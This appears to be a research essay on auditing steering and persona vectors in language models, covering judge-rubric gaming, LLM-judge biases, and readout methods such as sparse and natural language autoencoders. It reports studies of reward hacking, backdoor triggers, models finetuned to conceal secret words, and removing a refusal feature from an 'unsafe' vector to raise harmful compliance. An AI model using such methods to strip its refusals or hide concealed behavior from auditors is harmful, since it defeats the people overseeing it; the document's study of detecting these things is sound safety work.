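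A change that appears under prompting can still be unintended. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about a made-up character who loves both owls and acacia trees. The training alone didn't make the model express either preference. But when the researchers prompted it to prefer owls, it also named the acacia as its favorite tree in 56% of answers. Before this training, the model never did so under the same prompts.

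Liking owls does not entail liking acacias, so the prompted model's acacia preference came from a link it had learned from the documents. Steering with an owl vector built by the persona-vector recipe also produced the preference, in 60% of answers at the best combination of layer and dose. The rate still reached 70% after the researchers removed the vector's component along the acacia direction, so later processing in the model probably supplied the preference.

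The two checks therefore answer different questions, and together they suggest what to do:

| Side effect | Does the description entail it? | Does prompting produce it too? | Likely source | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples from a concision vector | Yes | Yes | The trait itself | The description, if the cost is too high |
| Acacias from an owl vector | No | Yes | A link inside the model | The model's training, or add a separate correction |
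| Rudeness from a concision vector (invented) | No | No | The vector or the dose | The contrastive data, method or dose |

A poorly worded prompt can make the second row harder to interpret, because the prompt might share a confound with the contrastive data. For example, an empathy prompt that dismisses facts would produce the same side effect as a vector built from it. Using several prompts written independently of the contrastive data makes this less likely.

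Links inside the model are hard to find because they can stay hidden until something triggers them. Hahm and colleagues reduced the rate of the acacia preference to 0% by training the model against it before finetuning it to prefer owls, but this required knowing which preference to look for.

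## Can the pipeline pass its own tests without implementing the trait?

A misreading of the trait can go unnoticed even when someone measures the trait, because the pipeline often uses the same written rubric to build the vector and to test it.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind defined specification gaming as behavior that literally satisfies an objective but misses its intended outcome. The same year, Geirhos and colleagues described shortcut learning, in which a model learns rules that work on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. For example, an image classifier might recognize cows by the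 grass behind them.

In the classic case of specification gaming, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players.

The steering pipeline can pass its own tests without implementing the trait, even if nothing in it is trying to game them, because people and software keep whichever answers, layers and doses score best. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model nearly always writes one of two answers, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6, but 2% of the time it writes a third with quality 0.4. Scoring the answers 60% on quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.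 This ranks the two common answers correctly, but choosing the highest score among all three selects the worst answer.

### One rubric, used three times

Suppose a rubric for "evil" gives half its points for harm and half for villainous phrasing. This invented example follows the error through the pipeline:

| Step | Candidate | Harm | Phrasing | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter answers | Calm advice on sabotage | 80 | 10 | 45 | Discarded |
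| Filter answers | Villain's monologue | 30 | 90 | 60 | Kept |
| Choose a layer | Layer 12 | 70 | 20 | 45 | Rejected |
| Choose a layer | Layer 18 | 40 | 80 | 60 | Chosen |
| Score the result | Layer 18, new questions | 40 | 80 | 60 | Reported as evil |

The filter puts villainous phrasing into the vector, the choice of layer favors that phrasing, and the final test counts it as success. Something similar may have happened with the evil vector that Qwen described as dread.

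Subbiah and colleagues used one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to filter the answers, choose the layer and dose, and score the result. To choose the layer and dose, they tried whole-number doses from 1 to 5 at two layers, with five questions per setting. They kept the setting with the highest trait score among those averaging at least 75 for coherence, then tried nearby doses in steps of 0.1. The final test used the same kind of question. Chen and colleagues had checked this judge against human judgments for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but not for most of the 36 writing preferences in the later study.

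Using different rubrics for the final test helps. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) describes vectors for harmful responses to people in crisis, such as minimizing their distress. For each trait, they picked the layer with the highest judged trait expression among those with coherence of at least 50. They then searched 43 combined settings, again balancing judged trait expression against coherence.

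For the main results, Chia and colleagues switched to two mental-health rubrics written by other researchers. On single messages, scores for the more strongly steered Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.3 to 3.1 out of 5 on one rubric and from 4.7 to 3.3 on the other, so the harm wasn't just a product of the original rubric. But in long conversations with Qwen2.5-1.5B, coherence fell from 93 to 42, and garbled text may account for some of the apparent harm there. The new rubrics measure the overall quality of support, so they can't show which of the traits the vectors implemented. Chia and colleagues left a comparison with human ratings to future work.

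A coherence floor can also cause loss. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports coherence scores for Gemma-3-27B when it was prompted, rather than steered, to show each of 20 traits. Apathetic answers averaged 45.5, self-deprecating ones 48.4 and sycophantic ones 60.2. Steering couldn't have damaged these answers, so the judge was probably marking down the traits themselves. With a floor of 50, the search would reject an apathy vector that reproduced the prompted answers perfectly. The rubric also reserves a coherence score of 100 for answers with "no hallucinations", so an answer that shows the hallucination trait should score below 100 even if it is otherwise coherent.

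### The best score is usually too high

Searching over settings inflates the winning score even if the rubric is perfect. Suppose we try 150 combinations of layer and dose, all of which would average 60 if we tested them forever. Each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. The largest of 150 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.65, so

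expected best score = 60 + 4 × 2.65 ≈ 70.6

The winner looks more than 10 points better than it is. A fresh set of questions removes this inflation, because the noise that made the setting win doesn't recur. But if 8 of the 60 points come from villainous phrasing, the fresh test will still give about 60, not 52, because it uses the same rubric.

The noise in each score depends on how many answers it averages. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 2 points, and the average of five has a standard error of about 9. Real searches usually inflate scores less than this calculation suggests, because some settings really are better and all of them are tested on the same questions.

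Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, searched 110 settings per behavior, combining 22 layers with five doses. They chose settings on one set of questions and reported results on another, which exposed at least one disappointing choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best of 15 sycophancy settings on the first set scored 82% on the second, compared with 86% without steering. The gap was only two questions out of 50, but a report based on the first set could have missed it.

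Their main proposal also reduces the amount of searching. For each layer, they compute

d′ = distance between the two averages / typical spread within each side

with both quantities measured along the steering vector. This uses only the activations that built the vector, so no judge is involved in ranking the layers. Trying doses at the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the full search's improvement on multiple-choice questions and 90–100% in free text, with 15 settings instead of 110. For equally good settings, that would cut the expected inflation from about 2.5 standard deviations to 1.7. Like Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio, though, d′ can't distinguish the trait from a confound.

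### Training a vector against a score

Researchers can also train a vector by gradient descent, which changes its numbers in small steps to improve a score. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares a difference in means with vectors trained in two ways. One method raises the probability of answers that show the concept, and the other uses preference pairs to raise the probability of the desired answer relative to the undesired one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a vector that was trained on preference pairs and then selected from candidates that differed in model, layer and length of training.

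A judge can influence this training through the data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) trained vectors on reasoning labeled as reward hacking, after a second round of judging by a language model. Any consistent mistake in the labels becomes part of what the vector learns to produce. None of these three studies trained a vector directly on a judge's score. Doing so would create the most opportunity for the vector to exploit the judge.

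An invented example shows why training applies more pressure than averaging. Suppose a rubric gives 1 point for each unit of caution and 2 for each unit of hedging words, and the two directions are perpendicular. In the contrastive data, cautious answers have 1 more unit of caution and 0.5 more of hedging:

| Vector of length one | Caution | Hedging | Rubric points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
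| Highest-scoring vector | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 |

The difference in means contains hedging in proportion to how much the examples differ in it. Optimization instead sets the amount of hedging by how efficiently it raises the score, so the optimized vector scores higher with half the caution. Choosing the best of 150 layers and doses can't alter the vector this much, because every candidate is still a difference in means, whereas training can change each of a vector's thousands of numbers separately.

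More optimization sometimes helps, though. Yang and colleagues found that steering methods with learned components tended to offer better trade-offs between concept expression and side effects than methods without optimization. Training against an imperfect score often helps at first in ordinary reinforcement learning too. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which true quality rose and then fell as training continued.

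If the score has little to do with quality, quality may not improve even early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a score based on surface features. The score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The reward-hacking study limits optimization pressure by ignoring each example once the vector fits it well enough.

### What judges reward besides the trait

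*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) distinguishes a judge's errors from its biases. Overlooking a false statement is an error. A judge is biased if its verdict changes when an irrelevant feature changes, such as formatting or an assertive tone, while the relevant quality stays the same. For trait scores, the trait's description determines which features are irrelevant, so an assertive tone matters when scoring caution but has little to do with humor.

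Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers that should have tied. Some pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other. The figures are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the first kind minus the share in which it preferred the second:

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
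|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown might be easier to read, so two people rated 30 of the style pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73–97% of the time. The length results are less uniform, with Claude slightly preferring shorter answers.

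These judges compared overall quality rather than scoring a trait, so the figures don't transfer directly to steering. But steering often makes answers longer or more elaborate, and a judge biased toward lists could score a "helpful" vector higher for adding them.

Judges also favor their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this even when a program could check each criterion. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although it made few mistakes overall. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

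Judges also favor answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges treated the same model's answers and found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points when the judge came from the same family. Familiarity may explain part of this advantage, because text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

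Self-preference probably matters less when a study compares a model with and without steering, since both sets of answers come from the same model. It could still matter if steering makes the text less familiar to the judge. It's a bigger concern when a study compares steering across model families.

Rewriting the rubric may not solve these problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of work on a judge for self-improving agents. Four rounds of changes to the rubric's content brought no progress, and the only gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output.

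### Why judges agree

The best argument for judges is that the experiments would be impractical without them. Human raters could hardly have filled in Ong and colleagues' matrix of side effects, for example. Different judges also tend to reach similar conclusions. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, three judges scored the same 88,000 responses, and their average concept scores for each setting correlated at 0.82 to 0.94.

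The judges agreed less on the details a pipeline uses. Their overall averages were 59, 48 and 40, so a filter with a cutoff of 50 would keep quite different answers depending on the judge. All three picked the same best setting for only 9 of the 20 concepts. Similarly, in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges gave the main method almost identical scores, +15.25% and +15.42%, but agreed on only 59% of individual comparisons.

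High agreement can also come from a shared bias. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the true trait, a bias that both judges share, and noise specific to that judge. In an invented case, the trait has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1:

| Variance of shared bias | Correlation between judges | Correlation of each judge with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/√5 = 0.89 |
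| 4 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The three judges in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* used the same rubrics, which came from the same descriptions as the contrastive prompts. Their agreement therefore can't rule out a mistake in a rubric, because a shared bias can make judges agree more while making each of them less accurate.

Judges share mistakes even on questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

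effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on a set of preference judgments, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By the same formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight models to a panel of frontier judges brought in more independent evidence. Neither study tested trait scores, where there is no answer key and shared errors are harder to find.

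Comparing a judge's labels with people's provides better evidence, particularly for concrete behaviors. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o matched human labels for refusal on 248 of 250 answers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement between a judge and people on violations of a behavioral rubric, close to the 88.9% agreement among people.

But human raters can repeat the rubric's mistake too. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that its judge's labels were 94% accurate when checked against a human annotator who used the judge's own protocol and definitions. This shows that the judge applied the definitions much as a person would. Testing whether the definitions captured the intended concept would require raters who work from the original description without seeing the rubric.

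A scorer that doesn't use the judge's prompt can reveal other disagreements. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared its judge with a search for explicit refusal phrases on 28,400 answers to harmless requests. The two agreed on 85% of the answers, but the judge counted 46% as refusals and the phrase search only 34%. The search would miss a refusal in unusual words, while the judge might count a merely hesitant answer as a refusal. Reading the answers they disagree on would show which one is closer to the intended behavior.

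## Can a direction be read back into words?

A judge scoring a vector for caution won't detect that it also increases flattery. Reading the vector directly could reveal content that nobody thought to test for. One attempt taught Qwen a new word for its evil vector, and several others are more direct.

### Listing the words a vector favors

To choose its next token, a model takes the dot product of its final activation with a stored vector u for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to the steering vector, skipping every layer in between:

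score of token t = uₜ · v

The highest-scoring tokens then serve as a description. This assumes that the skipped layers wouldn't change what the vector means, which is more plausible for vectors from later layers than from earlier ones.

The lens gave a fairly clear reading of one vector studied by Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They finetuned one layer of Gemma-3-12B to choose safe options over risky ones, and found that the finetuning mostly amounted to adding a single fixed vector. The lens's top ten tokens for this vector were "cautious", "cautions", six words for lowering or reducing in several languages, a Hindi word for "if", and "clarinet".

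Someone who didn't know where the vector came from might have called it "reduction". That would be a different finding, because quantity cues accounted for much of the effect of Kocielnik and colleagues' risk instructions. The scores don't help in choosing a label, since all ten were between 0.07 and 0.08, including the one for "clarinet".

Wang and colleagues also extracted vectors that helped the model identify a hidden arithmetic function or a city behind a codename, but the lens produced nothing interpretable for these. The best layer for one of the functions was layer 2, which may explain this, since almost the whole model still had to process the vector. Vectors for risk and safety that the researchers trained directly were also harder to read than those they extracted from finetuning. An unreadable list therefore doesn't show that a vector does nothing. Some contamination, such as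 a habit of writing numbered lists, has no characteristic word.

### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder could give a more detailed reading by writing the vector as a sum of a few learned features. Its encoder computes the strength of each feature, and its decoder adds the features back together:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Here x is the activation, W and b are learned numbers, and each d is the direction of one feature. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and training keeps most of the others at zero too.

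Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, warned against feeding a steering vector directly into this formula. When they did so with a Gemma-2-2B vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the strongest feature had a strength of 95.0. A vector of zeros gave the same feature a strength of 89.1, and four of the top five features were the same.

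The constant b causes this. All ordinary activations share a large component, and the encoder learns values of b that cancel it. Subtracting one average activation from another to get a steering vector removes that component, so b is no longer offset and switches features on by itself. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the component.

Their second reason is that a steering vector is a difference, so it can represent a decrease in a feature, to which the autoencoder can only assign zero. Of the features that were active on either side of the contrastive data, 51.2% were stronger on the negative side. The autoencoder can also activate the wrong feature. In one case, the steering vector moved away from a feature that was common in the negative examples, and the autoencoder activated another that pointed in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82) but was rarely active in either set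 of examples.

Both reasons still apply to an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations, but two methods avoid them. Mayne and colleagues proposed decomposing the activations on each side first and then subtracting the feature strengths, which allows negative differences. Zhao and colleagues' denoising method, published a year later, also decomposes the activations before comparing feature strengths. The drawback is that the autoencoder's errors enter twice, once for each side. The other method is to train an autoencoder on differences, as Joshi and colleagues did. Its training data don't contain the common part, and it can learn "fewer jokes" as a separate feature instead of needing a negative amount of "jokes".

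### Dissecting an "unsafe" vector

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, turned the second solution into a procedure for finding and removing unwanted parts. One of their vectors contrasted severely harmful answers with safe ones, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Record the activation at every token of the harmful and safe answers.
2. Match each harmful activation with the most similar safe one in the same batch, and subtract. If both come from the word "the", for instance, much of what remains should reflect the context.
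3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 features, with about four active at a time, and no constant in the decoder.
4. Steer the model with each feature separately, and have a judge name the feature by comparing the answers with unsteered ones.
5. Have judges pick out the features whose names describe unwanted content.
6. Remove a chosen feature from the original difference in means, with the same projection that Xenos and colleagues used to remove a known topic.

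Most of the names were topics we might expect from harmful answers, such as cyberattacks, explosives and manipulation. But in both models, some features made the model call a request illegal or withhold details, so the "unsafe" vector seems to have contained a push toward refusing. This may be because the models were reading harmful answers that someone else had written. A model trained to refuse may represent a request as illegal even while it reads an answer that complies.

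The researchers then steered with the vector before and after removing one rejection feature. The table shows scores on StrongREJECT, a test of how fully a model helps with harmful requests, from 0 to 1:

| Model and layer | No steering | "Unsafe" vector | Rejection feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, halfway up | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, three-quarters up | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
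| Llama, halfway up | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, three-quarters up | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

In three of the four settings, the original vector didn't make the model any less safe, which is odd given its name. Removing the rejection feature had a large effect in one setting, modest effects in two and almost none in the last. The removal also rescaled the vector to its original length, which slightly strengthens everything left in it. Removing a feature with an unrelated name, such as social media, would show how much of the effect is specific to rejection.

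The large increase is good evidence that a named part can matter, but much weaker evidence that the list of parts is complete or correct. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, they got a different list. For the higher layer in Llama, the autoencoder's surviving features were disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives, while singular value decomposition produced only the word "online". They acknowledge that the decomposition isn't unique, that it misses some concepts in the data, and that they had no human labels for checking the names the judges chose.

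The procedure also decomposes the differences between matched tokens, which don't average exactly to the difference in means, because several harmful tokens can be matched to the same safe token, leaving other safe tokens unmatched. A feature could therefore be important in the matched differences but minor in the vector that someone uses.

### Translating activations into English

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Both start by learning from summaries that Claude wrote,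 and reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction. The measure of success is

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

For three Claude models, this reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions have been useful in practice. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions contained references to Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data.

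Words can also be translated back into a vector. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit references in the description of its activation to mouse references, turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. The model stopped using "rabbit", and the edit succeeded about half the time.

The descriptions often contain false statements. Deleting a true statement usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead compare the description with the text the model was reading, and trust themes that recur over several tokens. A steering vector on its own has no accompanying text or neighboring tokens, so neither safeguard is available for it.

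Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a perfect reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. Suppose nearly all of a model's activations associated with caution come from texts about pensions. The description "a text about pensions" might then be enough to reconstruct those activations without mentioning caution.

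*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the usual objection that a verbalizer can rewrite the surrounding text without reporting anything else the activation contains. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that verbalizers may need the same training data as the model they describe, which suggests that verbalizers draw partly on their own knowledge. That paper predates natural language autoencoders, but these autoencoders also use a full language model, which could fill gaps with plausible guesses.

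#### Can it notice a known vector?

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions mention a deliberately added concept. They built steering vectors for 58 concepts, injected them at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while it processed unrelated documents, and had a judge check the descriptions for each concept.

The standard autoencoder is trained on activations from layer 24, but its output mentioned the concept more reliably when it was given activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that took many layers as input was more sensitive, which is unsurprising because those layers included the one with the injection. Sensitivity also improved through most of training.

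However, it fell when the researchers added a reward for factual accuracy. A judge checked each description against the document and its likely continuations, and the claims became substantially more accurate. But an injected concept isn't in the document, so a verbalizer that has learned to stay close to the text will probably leave it out. Contamination from a steering vector isn't in the text either, so a verbalizer that makes fewer errors about documents could be worse at auditing steering.

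The standard injection also had the same norm as a typical activation. A contaminant that makes up a small part of a steering vector would be much weaker, so a high detection rate for the standard injection wouldn't guarantee that the method could find it.

### Writing text to match a vector

Activation inversion produces example texts for a direction instead of descriptions of it. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text whose activations in the original model point in the same direction as a given vector. Anyone can check the match by running the original model on the text, whereas scoring a natural language autoencoder's description requires a second trained model.

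They tested the method on 334 difference-in-means vectors for AxBench concepts and 119 vectors trained to produce behaviors from a set of personality tests. A judge read eight texts for each vector and chose its concept from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| What the judge read | Text concepts | Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation inversion | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
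| Summary from the J-lens, which lists tokens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Closest passages in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| New human- or AI-labeled examples of the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Output of the untrained copy | 19.5% | 13.2% |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant. Natural language autoencoders can therefore often name a steering vector's main concept, even though they are trained on whole activations rather than differences between them.

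For text concepts, inversion did better than reading what the steered model wrote. This fits the distinction between detecting and steering, because inversion searches for text that lies along the vector and so shows what the vector detects. For the vector (1, −1) in the earlier two-number example, inversion could correctly produce cautious texts without showing how adding the vector affects length.

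#### Why the right name isn't enough

Choosing the right name out of ten shows only that it fits better than the other nine. Suppose a vector has two perpendicular components, 0.6 units of caution and 0.8 units of anxiety. The matching texts would be full of anxious people avoiding risks. If the candidates were caution, humor, fishing and seven other unrelated concepts, the judge would choose caution and be marked correct, although anxiety is the larger component. The evil vector would probably have passed this test too, unless dread was on the list.

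An open-ended description avoids this problem but can still omit a small component. Suppose a caution vector has 0.98 units of caution and 0.2 units of compliance with harmful requests. A text that shows only caution has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it, so also showing the compliance could raise the score by at most 0.02. On ordinary activations, De Schamphelaere and colleagues' best text out of 64 averaged only 0.87. Omitting the compliance would therefore lower the score by far less than the method's normal error.

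The same component makes up only 4% of the vector's squared length. Natural language autoencoders leave 20–40% of the variation in activations unexplained, so their training gives them little reason to describe a component this small. But a small component can still produce most of a vector's effect, as the surface cues did in Kocielnik and colleagues' task instructions.

Generating more texts may not help much. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that eight texts for the same feature had only about as much variety as two completely different ones. The method also failed to activate 29% of the features for lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of those for topics. This is a serious weakness for persona vectors, because unwanted formatting is one of the things they are most likely to pick up.

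### A test with planted contamination

We could measure these blind spots by contaminating a vector on purpose. Take a caution vector, c, and a flattery vector, s, both of length one and perpendicular, and mix them so that flattery makes up a chosen share, p, of the squared length:

v = √(1 − p) c + √p s

1. Make mixtures with p set to 0%, 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 50%.
2. Apply each reading method to every mixture, without telling the judge what to look for.
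3. Record how often the readings mention flattery, and subtract the rate at 0%. If flattery appears in 12% of readings for the 4% mixture and 10% for pure caution, the method has barely noticed it.
4. Steer with the same mixtures and find the smallest share that makes the model flatter people noticeably more.

If 4% is enough to change behavior but flattery doesn't appear in the readings until 25%, a reading without flattery doesn't rule out a change in behavior between those two levels. The test should be repeated with formatting, length and harmful compliance, since a method may detect some of these better than others.

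No published study appears to have done this, but a few experiments come close. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 48 small backdoors, each making a model produce certain words after a trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary word, 85% of the texts written from the backdoor's output direction contained one of the planted words. When the trigger was a three-digit code, the share fell to 21%, and none of the texts written from the input direction named the code. Each direction was trained only for its backdoor, so unwanted content that makes up a small part of a direction would presumably be harder to find.

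Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested actual mixtures, using word analogies in four models. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they computed

h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

and had a natural language autoencoder describe the result. Across the analogies, 80–87% of descriptions named the answer, here "queen". The two added words had equal weight, but one (here "woman") appeared in 45–78% of descriptions and the other ("king") in only 27–34%. The subtracted word almost never appeared.

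"Queen" summarizes this mixture well, but an auditor needs to know which concepts went into it. If a mixture of caution and flattery were described as "tact", it would sound harmless. The test was also easier than reading a real steering vector, because adding two activations and subtracting one preserves the part they have in common.

The same researchers also described actual differences between the activations of models trained to hide a secret word and those of the original model. These differences contained both the word and the concealment, but in most of the models, token positions that revealed the word tended not to reveal the concealment, and vice versa. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that a dominant concept may crowd out others in a short description. Results also depend heavily on position when the verbalizer reads the finetuned model's activations directly. *Selecting The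 Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of twelve such models named the secret word at only 14–27% of positions.

A fluent description can hide harmful content in the same way. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied models that others had finetuned on bad advice. The descriptions of these models typically opened with a genre, such as a blog-style article with financial tips. Nearly every description included the genre, but only some included the subject of the finetuning. An AI agent reading them usually took the genre for the main finding and missed the misalignment.

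Further training can make a verbalizer better at finding one ingredient and worse at finding another. When the researchers rewarded the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer for naming secret words, it named them 26 percentage points more often in models it hadn't trained on. But it mentioned concealment 9 points less often on average, and 56 points less often at one position. The Gemma-3-12B verbalizer improved slightly at both. Anyone who trains a verbalizer to find known contaminants should therefore test it on others it was never rewarded for naming.

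## How should a translation be audited from start to finish?

A verbal readout can miss a small component that still changes behavior, so an audit also has to test the examples, the vector and the steered model. We follow one trait, "admits uncertainty when evidence is weak", through the audit. All results for this trait are invented, but results credited to named studies are real. The auditor should write down all the cutoffs before running any tests, because a generous cutoff is easy to justify after seeing the results.

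### Step 1: split the description into clauses

The description contains a behavior and a condition, and a vector could deliver one without the other. It also leaves open whether a model that admits uncertainty should still give an answer. Suppose the people who wrote it settle on three clauses:

1. When the evidence is weak, the model says so.
2. When the evidence is strong, the model answers without adding doubt.
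3. In both cases, the model gives the answer that the evidence best supports.

In this audit, "evidence" means the document supplied with the question, which is easy to vary. Ong and colleagues have separate rubrics for keeping claims within the available evidence and for disclosing uncertainty, which covers the model's own confidence and gaps in knowledge. When a document gives little support for a fact the model learned in training, the evidence is weak, but there is little reason to doubt the answer.

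Testing the model's own uncertainty is harder, because the doubt it expresses often doesn't match it. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, estimated a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings varied. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between this estimate and expressed doubt ranged from 0.05 to 0.59 across three sets of questions.

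Next, the auditor lists near neighbors, traits that would produce similar answers to the most obvious test questions. General low confidence adds doubt to every answer, brevity leaves out unsupported claims, and refusal withholds the answer. Hedging can also be a form of politeness. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status, such as a manager.

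A short addition to a trait's description can distinguish it from similar traits. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), sensation seeking, financial risk-taking and lack of premeditation all involve accepting a risky action, so the descriptions specify whether the attraction is stimulation, payoff or immediacy. The second clause here likewise distinguishes the trait from general low confidence. Someone who hasn't seen the contrastive prompts should then write the scoring rubric from these clauses, so that the rubric doesn't repeat any misreading in the prompts.

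### Step 2: try to predict the labels from surface features

If a simple classifier can use length or punctuation to tell which answers show the trait, the vector will probably contain those features. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports this check on replies written at five levels from cold to warm. A classifier using seven surface features, including word count and pronouns, identified the level 43.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The warmest reply was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases. The paper suggests using the check to decide whether to accept a steering dataset.

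Suppose we hold out 200 pairs and predict which answer in each pair admits uncertainty. Guessing would usually be right in

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 50% ± 7 points

of pairs. Choosing the longer answer is right in 78%, because admitting doubt takes an extra sentence. The auditor therefore has the confident answers rewritten with an extra sentence of detail, and the figure falls to 55%, which is within the range for guessing.

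Word counts require more judgment, because words like "unclear" belong to the trait. The concern is that a vector may contain little more than one stock phrase. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds vectors from lists of clue words, rejects lists that contain the target word or a variant of it. *PoolBench* (2026) describes a useful follow-up, masking the words most strongly associated with a confound and rerunning the classifier.

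A pair can also fail because its two sides hardly differ. Hundia and colleagues tried the AxBench recipe, in which a language model edits an ordinary answer to add the concept. In one pair about self-preservation, both answers included almost the same disclaimers about lacking real feelings, so neither took a clear position. Ordinary answers may already express doubt, so someone should read a sample to check that the answers meant to be confident are.

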